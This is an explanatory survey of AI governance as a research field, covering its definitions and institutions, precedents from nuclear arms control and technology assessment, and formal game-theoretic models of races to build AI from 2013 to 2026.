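# The Emergence of AI Governance as a Research Field

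## What AI governance research is and who does it

AI governance is the study and improvement of the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers might ask how a regulator could check a company's claims about how safe its models are, or what two rival states would need to know about each other before either agreed to slow its AI development.

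The field is young and began very small. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the yearly budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces its origins to a group that began at Yale in 2016 and a programme that began at Oxford in 2017. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, founded the centre in 2018. Even in early 2022, Clarke (2022) guessed in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* that only around 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects, a count that leaves out everyone with other motives.

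### Two definitions

In his research agenda, *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) wrote that the field "studies how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". By advanced AI he meant systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. He listed political, economic, military and ethical sides to the problem, and he counted forecasts of technical progress as part of the work. The definition covers many disciplines but only advanced AI, so a study of how a city council buys parking software has no obvious place in it.

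Luke Muehlhauser wrote the other definition in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, the field's largest early funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defines AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that "will affect social outcomes from the development and deployment of AI systems". The term here refers to governance itself rather than the study of it. The definition covers any AI system and any social outcome, so it includes the parking software. Muehlhauser also counted practical work alongside research, so a civil servant who gets a good rule adopted is doing AI governance as much as the academic who thought of it.

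Muehlhauser narrowed the scope only when describing what the funder would pay for. Whatever a grantee's motives, he wanted the work to raise the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Dafoe worried about much the same future, but he made that concern part of his definition of the field, while Muehlhauser made it a criterion for grants. Someone who studies present-day algorithms therefore belongs to the field under Muehlhauser's definition and has to show a link to advanced AI only to get a grant, whereas Dafoe's definition requires that link to be in the field at all.

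Dafoe later moved towards the wider sense. In the 2019 slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe separated a descriptive meaning (the processes by which people make and carry out decisions) from a normative one (a good set of such processes). Dafoe (2022) kept that distinction in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook, where the sentence from 2018 appears as only "one formulation".

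Even so, rival terms multiplied. Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, collected definitions of "AI strategy", "AI policy", "AI macrostrategy", "longtermist AI governance" and other terms, and concluded that the field tends to coin concepts and then dispute them. He calls its members an epistemic community, which in political science means a network of experts whose shared beliefs shape their policy advice. Researchers at and around the RAND Corporation gave nuclear strategy its vocabulary (deterrence, crisis stability, second-strike capability) over about fifteen years, and the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) argues that AI governance still has nothing comparable. The institute proposes a new body of roughly fourteen resident scholars with about $12 million a year.

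### Safety, ethics and governance

Dafoe distinguished AI governance more carefully from technical AI safety than from any other neighbouring field. Safety researchers study how to build AI systems that behave as people intend, while governance researchers study the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use those systems. In a footnote, he allowed that the two could be treated as exclusive and exhaustive categories of the work that beneficial AI requires.

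If these categories are exhaustive, AI ethics has no subject matter of its own. It studies fairness, accountability and transparency, mostly in systems already in use, such as software that sorts job applicants. Dafoe's early slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, list fairness and accountability in hiring, loans and policing among the near-term governance challenges. Ethics researchers have their own conferences and draw on critical theory and the social study of science, and many would probably object to having their work classed as governance.

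Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the difference between safety and ethics researchers to how each group explains a failure. Suppose a bank's model rejects creditworthy borrowers from poor districts. A safety researcher tends to suspect that the developers gave the model the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look at the history of unequal lending in the data and ask whose interests the objective served.

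They also tried to measure how separate the camps are. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations joined authors from the same camp, and only 9.5% of the papers mixed the two vocabularies. The separation looks real, but the 83.1% figure needs some care, because the sorting relied on keywords and 51% of authors with at least two papers (the only ones in the author network) fell into the mixed category. Conference proceedings also miss much of governance research, which tends to come out as reports and policy briefs.

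The three fields overlap when an outsider has to judge a system. In the bank example, safety researchers work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, while ethics researchers want transparency, so that the borrower can learn why the loan was refused. Governance researchers ask who may demand the explanation and what happens to a bank that won't give one. The fields also overlap on supervision. Roytburg and Miller pair the safety problem of "scalable oversight" (how people can supervise systems too complex for them to check directly) with the ethical problem of who answers for harm. Making much progress on either problem requires a body with the power to inspect.

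Governance also depends on facts that have to come from technical research. Dafoe pointed out that if developers can prevent catastrophe for an extra 1 to 10% of a system's cost, familiar institutions can probably manage the problem. If safety more than doubles the cost, every competitor has a strong reason to skip it, and the political task becomes far harder. But governance can rely too heavily on technical methods. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, criticises risk frameworks that concentrate on models and computational tests, since these alone cannot deal with real-world harm.

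In *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Bullock, Chen and colleagues put a chapter on ethics and another on alignment directly after Dafoe's overview, which suggests that academics, at least, have accepted a broad definition of the field. Dafoe says ethics and safety are often wrongly portrayed as being in conflict, though the dispute has continued.

### Who does the work

Clarke arranges the work in a sequence that starts with strategy research, which looks for the right high-level goals. Research on plans to reach those goals comes next, followed by the drafting of concrete policies, advocacy, and implementation by civil servants or companies. Field-building, meaning money and effort spent on people, institutions and networks, is separate from the sequence. Later stages can also inform earlier ones, as when an advocate discovers that no ministry has the authority to do what the researchers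 recommend.

University centres focus mainly on research. One example is GovAI, although it left Oxford in 2021 and is now an independent non-profit. It publishes in journals and at conferences, advises decision-makers, and runs fellowships and events. The people it trains may be as important as its papers. Its alumni have gone to governments, think tanks, and the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

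Think tanks write for officials and work to their calendar. They also bring together people who would not otherwise sign a joint document. In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) hosted experts from AI companies, universities and civil society at Bellagio in Italy for several days of talks about open models, which developers release for others to use and adapt. The participants co-signed a document that set out their agreed conclusions and listed the questions still open. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) does think-tank work from inside Georgetown University, so an organisation's affiliation is a poor guide to what kind of organisation it is.

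Policy teams inside AI companies also publish research, and Clarke lists DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the academic centres. Only these teams can produce company policy, such as a rule on which results to publish when criminals might use them. Their staff see models and plans that outsiders don't, but they work for firms with a commercial interest in what the research concludes.

Funders shape much of the field through their grants. Open Philanthropy has funded university centres, think tanks, scholarships and OpenAI itself. It also supplied ideas, such as Muehlhauser's emphasis on "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether reaching a policy goal would do good or harm. For example, tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might hand the lead to states with lower standards. This uncertainty is one reason the money went to research, training and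 advice before it went to campaigns.

### Transformative AI, effective altruism and longtermism

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. This definition depends on the AI's effect on the world, so the system need not think like a person. Muehlhauser gives the example of a narrow program in nuclear command that accidentally sets off a war. Dafoe used a lower threshold in 2018, "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", and *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some writers use the term for changes only as large as those electricity brought. People who give different dates for transformative AI may therefore be forecasting different things.

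Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. It gave the field much of its early staff and money, and some of its ways of thinking. Dafoe told researchers to prefer questions that are important, tractable and neglected, which are the criteria effective altruists use to compare causes. He also explained that his agenda focused on extreme risks partly because its readers, including many effective altruists, prioritized extreme stakes.

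Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Open Philanthropy placed its AI work in a longtermist portfolio, reasoning that a badly handled transition could damage the prospects of every later generation. People can easily do the same work without that motive. Clarke's overview listed CSET's output as relevant to longtermist goals, but one reader objected that very few people at the centre approached these issues as longtermists.

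### How to tell whether research influenced policy

People who say this field succeeded mostly mean that a paper or a former researcher changed what a government or company did. As evidence, they usually cite wording that a law shares with earlier research, researchers who moved into office, timing, and the testimony of officials. Muehlhauser opened his account of the grants with a case from nuclear policy that includes most of these kinds of evidence.

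In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke apart with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote its report. Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged for them to present the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter stayed afterward with the senators' aides and drafted what became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid for former Soviet states to dismantle their weapons. Nunn recalled in 1995 that the report had "an astounding effect" and that he and Lugar had built a consensus in three to four weeks.

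Dafoe repeated Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI and Clarke adopted Muehlhauser's definition of governance, and both said so in footnotes. Few claims about AI policy will be documented that well, and each kind of evidence is weak by itself. Shared wording shows that a text was reused, but not who decided anything. Statutes don't footnote their sources, so when a law matches a paper, the researcher may have supplied the words, the law and the paper may both have copied a third document, or an official who had already decided may have asked for a draft.

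Careers are just as ambiguous as evidence of influence, since a ministry may hire a researcher because it already wants what she recommends. Timing can mislead too, because one alarming product can prompt both the paper and the law. Testimony has the great merit of coming from people who were present, but Nunn was speaking four years later, at a public forum, about a law that bears his name, and he had nothing to lose by being generous with credit.

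Agreement between independent kinds of evidence is much more convincing, and the Nunn-Lugar case is strong in this respect. But it doesn't show whether the law would have passed anyway. By Carter's own later account, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he arrived to brief them. His report may have brought the votes, improved the drafting, or sped up the law by a few weeks, but there is no way to test what would have happened without it. Drafts from before and after a meeting would show what the meeting changed, but not whether somebody else would have made the same change a month later. This is even harder to judge in AI policy, because several groups often push similar proposals at once.

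Research can also have influence that leaves no trace in any text. Clarke, following Dafoe, distinguishes research that yields a product for decision-makers from research whose main benefit is the expertise, contacts and credibility gained by the people who did it. A search for matching phrases would miss the influence of the second kind. People in the field at first made modest claims about what it had achieved. Muehlhauser presumed that even the work he most valued had improved the odds only very slightly, and a commenter on Clarke's overview doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation.

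### Main dates

- **2013:** Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute publish a model of a race to build AI.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which Dafoe later recommends as an overview of the field's issues.
- **2015:** Open Philanthropy makes the earliest grant on its AI governance list, to the Future of Life Institute.
- **2016:** Karnofsky defines transformative AI in May. The Global Politics of AI Research Group starts at Yale.
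- **2017:** The Governance of AI Program starts at Oxford.
- **2018:** Dafoe founds GovAI and, in August, publishes the first full version of his research agenda.
- **2019:** Open Philanthropy funds CSET at Georgetown.
- **2021:** GovAI leaves Oxford and becomes an independent non-profit.
- **2023:** Researchers and others call for a moratorium on the most powerful AI experiments. "Frontier AI", a name for the most capable general-purpose models of the day, becomes a disputed term in debates about regulation.
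- **November 2025:** Open Philanthropy changes its name to Coefficient Giving.

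## Models from arms control and technology policy before 2013

Long before AI governance was a field, scholars studied how to live with technologies that could do enormous harm. Arms control, which grew up around nuclear weapons, deals with limits that rival states might accept together but wouldn't risk alone. Technology policy deals with how a society can notice an invention's gradual effects while there is still time to change course. AI governance took ideas from both, though often less directly than the resemblance suggests.

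### Arms control and its experts

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave arms control its classic definition in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961): any military cooperation between likely enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. Disarmament is only one way of doing this. If two states keep their missiles in the open, where a surprise attack would destroy them, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis, and each knows that the other does too. If both bury their missiles in concrete silos, each has less reason to fire first, even though neither has given up a weapon.

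These ideas were of limited use unless people in Moscow shared them. The Pugwash conferences, which began in the Canadian village of that name in 1957, let scientists from both sides of the Cold War discuss nuclear weapons privately, as individuals rather than delegates. Foundations then funded permanent institutions for this kind of work. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who attended Pugwash meetings, started a programme on science and international affairs at Harvard in 1973 with money from the Ford Foundation. Ash Carter, who would brief the senators in the Nunn-Lugar case, later directed the centre that grew out of it.

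Political scientists had a theory of such networks by 1992, when Peter Haas edited a journal issue on epistemic communities. In Haas's account, members of these communities share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging claims, and a policy project. He argued that the communities have the most influence when officials face a problem so unfamiliar that they can't tell what would serve their own interests.

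Emanuel Adler applied the theory to nuclear arms control in the same issue. He argued that American strategists and scientists developed the ideas, that their government adopted them, and that the Soviet leadership came to share enough of them to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited defences against missiles because a state has more reason to strike first if it thinks it can shoot down the enemy's surviving missiles. Adler also stressed that no two nuclear-armed states had fought a nuclear war, so the strategists' models had never been tested in practice and the choice between them was largely political. Researchers who write about AI systems that nobody has built yet are in a similar position.

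### The Nunn-Lugar programme as a model

Luke Muehlhauser began Open Philanthropy's account of its grants with the Nunn-Lugar Act, mainly because the danger it addressed and the result it achieved were both large.

Besides its weapons, the Soviet Union had over 600 metric tons of fissile material and more than a million workers at nuclear facilities, many of them in severe financial trouble as the economy collapsed. *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a report by Carter and his co-authors, warned that losing even 0.01% of the stockpile, or about three of its 27,000 weapons, could bring destruction unseen since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, calculated that a 99% success rate could still leave 250 weapons loose. Recent diplomacy gave little reason for optimism, since talks between Reagan and Gorbachev at Reykjavik had broken down in 1986 over American plans for missile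 defence.

The 1991 law got around some of this by paying for a job that both sides wanted done. The United States supplied hundreds of millions of dollars and scientific expertise, which the former Soviet states used to dismantle weapons and to secure and account for what was left. By 2013, according to Muehlhauser, the programme had eliminated more than 7,616 warheads, 926 intercontinental missiles and 498 missile sites. It had also expanded to other kinds of weapons and to states besides Russia.

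The programme probably wasn't responsible for all of these reductions. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the START treaty in July 1991, before the law was passed, and it already required deep cuts in missiles and launchers. Without the programme, some of that hardware would still have been eliminated, though perhaps more slowly and less securely.

Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that he was using the case only to show that technology governance can have a large impact by reducing a catastrophic risk. He was not suggesting that AI risks resemble loose nuclear weapons, or that aggressive arms control for AI was urgent. He also admitted that the funder might never pay for AI governance work that was as effective.

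The caveat matters because Nunn-Lugar was an unusually easy case for outside experts. The danger was visible, the recipients needed money, and the senators already wanted a plan. The example is also subject to selection bias, since a funder looking for inspiration will pick a task force that led to a law over one whose report went unread. Nunn-Lugar shows that the most successful grants can achieve a lot, but it is very weak evidence of what a typical grant achieves.

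### Technology policy: from Asilomar to anticipatory governance

The best-known case of scientists restraining their own research comes from biology. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California, with some lawyers and journalists present, and agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

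The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA got agreement partly by keeping the agenda small. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings, and they treated safety as a question for specialists. The meeting appeals to people who hope AI developers will also agree to restrict their own research, but Sheila Jasanoff and other scholars of science have criticised it as a model because it framed the issues so narrowly.

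The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies and set out options for legislators. Its board was split evenly between the two parties. Congress closed the office in 1995 during a wider round of budget cuts, but the Dutch and Danish officials who had copied it continued their work and became leaders in involving the public in such assessments (Brundage, 2019). Brundage's *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is the doctoral dissertation that did most to connect this tradition to AI.

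Any office of this kind faces a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology easily early in its life, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a town could easily have planned its streets around something other than the car, had anyone foreseen the traffic. By 1960 the traffic was obvious, but the town had already built motorways. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this and recommended choices that people could later reverse.

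The Human Genome Project took another approach. From 1990 its American funders set aside 3% of the budget, later 5%, for research on ethical, legal and social implications. This produced a great deal of scholarship, but the scholars mostly worked separately from the laboratories and had little influence on the research done there. When Congress was considering large investments in nanotechnology, Langdon Winner, who studies the politics of technology, testified that ethical and scientific work needed to be more closely integrated than they had been in the genome project.

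The resulting law funded two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society. Researchers at the Arizona State University center developed *anticipatory governance*. David Guston defined it as a broad capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible", a phrase that reads like a reply to Collingridge. The researchers explored several plausible futures without predicting which would occur, asked the public about them, and placed social scientists in laboratories so that the scientists there would think about consequences as they worked.

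### Robot law and autonomous weapons

AI had some governance scholarship of its own by then. The journals *AI & Society* and *Artificial Intelligence and Law* date from 1987 and 1992, but Brundage judged that neither won a lasting place in the debate, and guessed that this was because too few people felt any urgency. Lawyers found a livelier forum in the We Robot conferences, which began in 2012. In 2011, a group convened by a British research council published principles of robotics, which held that robots are products and that people remain responsible for them.

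The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, had the clearest demand. Academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012, and a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. The campaigners followed the model of the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, which willing states had adopted without waiting for the great powers. Schelling and Halperin had instead prioritized including the great powers, since an agreement that left out the United States or the Soviet Union would have done nothing for nuclear stability.

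### What Dafoe and Brundage used

A strict test of whether these precedents are ancestors of AI governance is whether the field's early texts used them. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda and Brundage's dissertation are good texts to check, because Brundage wrote much of the dissertation while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe ran his programme. The two men knew each other's work but drew on largely different traditions.

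Dafoe cites Adler's article once, in a footnote to the ABM Treaty, which he lists with the failed Baruch Plan as an episode to learn from. He draws on the article for its history and doesn't use the theory of epistemic communities. Matthijs Maas later applied that label to the field itself. Dafoe doesn't mention Schelling, Halperin, Haas, Pugwash or Nunn-Lugar. He also leaves out the Office of Technology Assessment, Collingridge and the genome project's ethics budget, and he refers to Asilomar only for the AI principles that came out of a 2017 meeting there.

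The lack of citations to Schelling is weak evidence against his influence, however. Dafoe writes about first-strike advantages, crisis escalation, commitment problems and the balance between attack and defence, all terms that scholars of international politics learn and can use without citing anyone. He also draws on nuclear literature that has little to do with treaties, citing Scott Sagan and Eric Schlosser on nuclear weapons accidents and close calls to support the claim that safety takes constant organisational effort. He lists autonomous weapons among his near-term problems, as a "lite" version of later ones, but doesn't mention the campaign.

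Brundage is much closer to technology policy, partly through Guston, who supervised his doctorate. He mentioned Asilomar in a single clause and the Office of Technology Assessment in a short history, but he took much of his method from anticipatory governance. He worked within its successor, *responsible research and innovation*, and judged AI governance by whether people explore different futures, include those affected, question their own assumptions, and change course in response to what they learn. He found it weak on all four counts. For comparison, he described public forums on asteroid policy held for NASA, where representative groups of citizens studied prepared material and questioned experts before the agency chose between real options. The White House's 2016 AI workshops, two of which he attended, were poorly designed by that standard.

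Brundage then tried some of the methods himself and reported mixed results. A scenario workshop in June 2017 ran out of time, and a computer simulation of openness in AI research was never fully developed. Consulting experts worked better and contributed to a widely read 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. The experts foresaw fake media in general but missed some specific forms. Pornographic videos with other people's faces inserted began to circulate while the report was still being written. This is a clear example of Collingridge's dilemma, although Brundage's bibliography has no entry for Collingridge.

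Brundage used game theory to ask whether competition over AI has to be a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. It might instead be a Stag Hunt, in which each side does best when both cooperate, and defects only because it fears cooperating alone. In that case, credible signals of intent could be enough to keep both sides cooperating. The argument resembles Schelling's, but Brundage's listed sources are textbooks and a 1998 article on the offence-defence balance, with nothing by Schelling, Halperin or Haas.

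Anticipatory governance's influence on Brundage is well documented. Arms control also had an influence, but mostly through shared vocabulary. Pugwash and Collingridge look more like apt parallels than sources these two authors used. Brundage observed that writers on responsible innovation had mostly worked separately from writers on AI governance.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Dafoe told researchers to ask how each historical analogy fails, and the nuclear analogy fails in several ways. Governments built and owned nuclear weapons, so a treaty between two governments bound nearly all the important actors. Private companies do much of the leading work on AI, so a state that promised to limit AI would first need to know what its own companies were doing and have the legal power to stop them.

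AI also has far more uses than a warhead. The difference is smaller for nuclear material, since enriched uranium can fuel a power station, but it is still large. Brundage gives the example of computer vision, where the same advances help doctors read scans and police watch crowds. A strict limit on such a capability would hold back hospitals and manufacturers as well as armies, and an inspector might not be able to tell from the development work which of them a system was for.

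The biggest difference between AI models and nuclear weapons is probably that models can be easily copied. When OpenAI released the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 in November 2019, a public website was running it in less than an hour. Blowing up a missile silo eliminates it, but deleting a model leaves the copies on other people's machines. Nunn-Lugar's scorecard of warheads and launchers has no obvious equivalent for software. Dafoe's notes cite cyber weapons as a sign that arms control may have much less to offer for some technologies.

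Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other domains on how easily states could define compliance, verify it, survive the other side's cheating, and resist the temptation to cheat, but he did not conclude that agreement was hopeless. Governments might come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to their existence, he thought, and relations between China and the West were relatively cooperative. He made that judgement about relations in August 2018, before the American export controls on advanced chips.

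The comparison works better for the hardware that developers use to train AI. Brundage noted that experiments at Google Brain and DeepMind routinely used hundreds or thousands of computing cores, compared with fewer than a hundred elsewhere. Processors can't be copied over the internet, and an inspector could at least count them.

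## Research on races to build AI, 2013 to 2026

When Miles Brundage asked whether competition over AI has to be a Prisoner's Dilemma, there was already one formal answer. In October 2013, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published an eight-page report on a race in which each team can go faster by taking less care. Many researchers who later modeled AI races extended the report's model or began by objecting to one of its assumptions.

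### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

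A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds first, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ reflects how much teams differ in ability. When it is large, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins, but when it is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more able one.

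Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. The teams then all face the same choice, and the task is to find a level of safety that no team would want to change if the others had chosen it too (a Nash equilibrium). Take a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing to a rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is es × ε/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

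es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

If the formula gives more than 1, teams simply choose 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5 and five teams each choose s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The teams gain nothing from cutting safety, because they all cut it equally and each still wins one time in n, as it would if everyone took full precautions. With two teams, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe. Complete safety isn't stable, though. If one team is completely safe, the other does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82. The first team then has reason to go lower still, and this continues until both reach 0.5.

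If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(ne − e + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins and only has to make sure the runner-up doesn't find it worthwhile to overtake. If the leader has safety level s and an advantage in capability of Δ, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ to win, and it prefers to lose if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e (again capped at 1), which is low when its advantage is narrow.

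The chances of disaster below follow from the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised that information makes the race more dangerous. The table supports them, since the column for total ignorance is always the safest. But ignorance of one's own capability is an odd baseline. They defended it in a footnote by arguing that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. A company that can test its models against its rivals' is less ignorant, so the comparison between the last two columns, where teams know either only their own capabilities or everyone's, is probably more relevant now. Sharing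 information lowers the risk at low enmity. At an enmity of 1, it makes no difference until μ exceeds 1, and then it raises the risk. With two teams and μ = 2, the risk is 33% if teams know only their own capabilities and 42% if they know everyone's.

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and μ is large, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is about 1.3% with five teams and about 3% with two. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that merging teams was generally helpful, as were building trust and sharing technology to reduce enmity.

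### Which assumptions matter

Dafoe cited the model in 2018 when he wrote that racing probably makes misaligned AI much more likely. The model's score assumes that safety slows a team down, so the model shows only that racing is dangerous if that assumption is true. Dafoe defended the assumption separately, arguing that safety research plausibly takes a lot of time and money. Anyone who thinks that careful developers also build better products, and so lose little by being careful, has no reason to accept the 2013 numbers.

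The rule that the highest score always wins also matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a contest between two states in which the better performer is only more likely to win. They added a parameter m for how decisive a lead is. A state that leads by 0.5 wins about 62% of the time when m = 1 and over 99% of the time when m = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities leads states that find they are far apart to relax, and states that find they are close to cut safety drastically. The second effect is larger only in very decisive races. In other races, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, so the 2013 warning about information is much less general than it sounds.

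Better information might have slowed at least one past race. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The disaster in the 2013 model also hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. That assumption fits extinction, but it fits less well when a faulty product ruins its maker. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues modelled the second case, in which unsafe developers move faster but bear the risk themselves. Developers in their model therefore have a private reason to be careful, which is much weaker when the harm falls on everybody.

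The teams in the 2013 model choose once and never see what the others chose, so no team can slow down, wait to see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. Economists studied that possibility in 2026.

### Talk of a race

Enmity is the factor that people can most easily change by talking. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners and states to distrust each other, even if no one was really racing. The 2013 report, which Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped with, calls its subject an "AI arms race" in its first sentence.

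Dafoe made a similar argument in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published as Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin apparently made it off the cuff while commenting on students' science projects at a televised event, and he went on to say that Russia would share its AI with the world. The media reported the remark but mostly left out what he said about sharing. In Dafoe's view, a false impression of this kind is enough to start a race. A government that thinks AI has little military value still has to worry if it believes its rival thinks otherwise.

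In the 2013 model, such talk would raise enmity (e). For two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with μ = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from zero to 50%. The real effect of a speech on a government's intentions is unknown, and avoiding the subject altogether would mean giving up on coordination too. Dafoe recommended discussing the problem without frightening other countries' security officials.

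Reassurance could slow a race driven by fear. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition might lead companies to spend too little on safety even when all of them would prefer higher standards, and that cooperation is easier when companies trust each other, share the gains and lose little if a partner cheats. They didn't build a formal model, but their conditions for cooperation match the results of later models.

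### Laggards and the number of firms

In the 2013 model, a race is more dangerous when it is close. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that whether this is true depends on how the laggard views losing. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they can use it or wait until they understand it better. They can also choose between a powerful version and a safer one.

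If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have a real chance, the laggard mostly waits and the risk is lower than in a close race. If enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance, it gambles, and the risk falls once it catches up. They compare this to runners near the finish. A runner level with a rival has little reason to cheat, and one far behind gives up, but one slightly behind can win only by cheating.

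The same model gives safety researchers some reason for caution. Making a risky technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk, because states that had been holding back decide it is now safe enough to use. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk. That level is lower when enmity is high, because states are then more willing to use dangerous versions anyway.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from real people, who leaned more towards unsafe development when they fell behind in a simplified game. This fits the idea of the frustrated laggard. Unlike a lagging company, though, the players did not have to answer to investors, boards or regulators.

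The number of real-world competitors is hard to determine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 projects on artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as a person) in 37 countries, but few projects are serious contenders, and how close China's are is a separate empirical question. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) divided a fixed pool of resources among firms and found that a more fragmented industry devotes more to speed and less to safety. They also found that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

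### Is racing in a country's interest?

By 2025 the debate had shifted from companies to states, particularly to whether the United States should race to build superintelligence before China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces the case for racing to an old idea in international relations, that a state with far superior power keeps the peace because no other state dares to fight it. On this view, delaying AI development for safety checks endangers national security.

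*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma and then rejects the payoffs. It argues that racing increases several risks, that the prize may be smaller than advocates think, and that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. The last point damages the case most, because a Prisoner's Dilemma takes the rival's choice as given.

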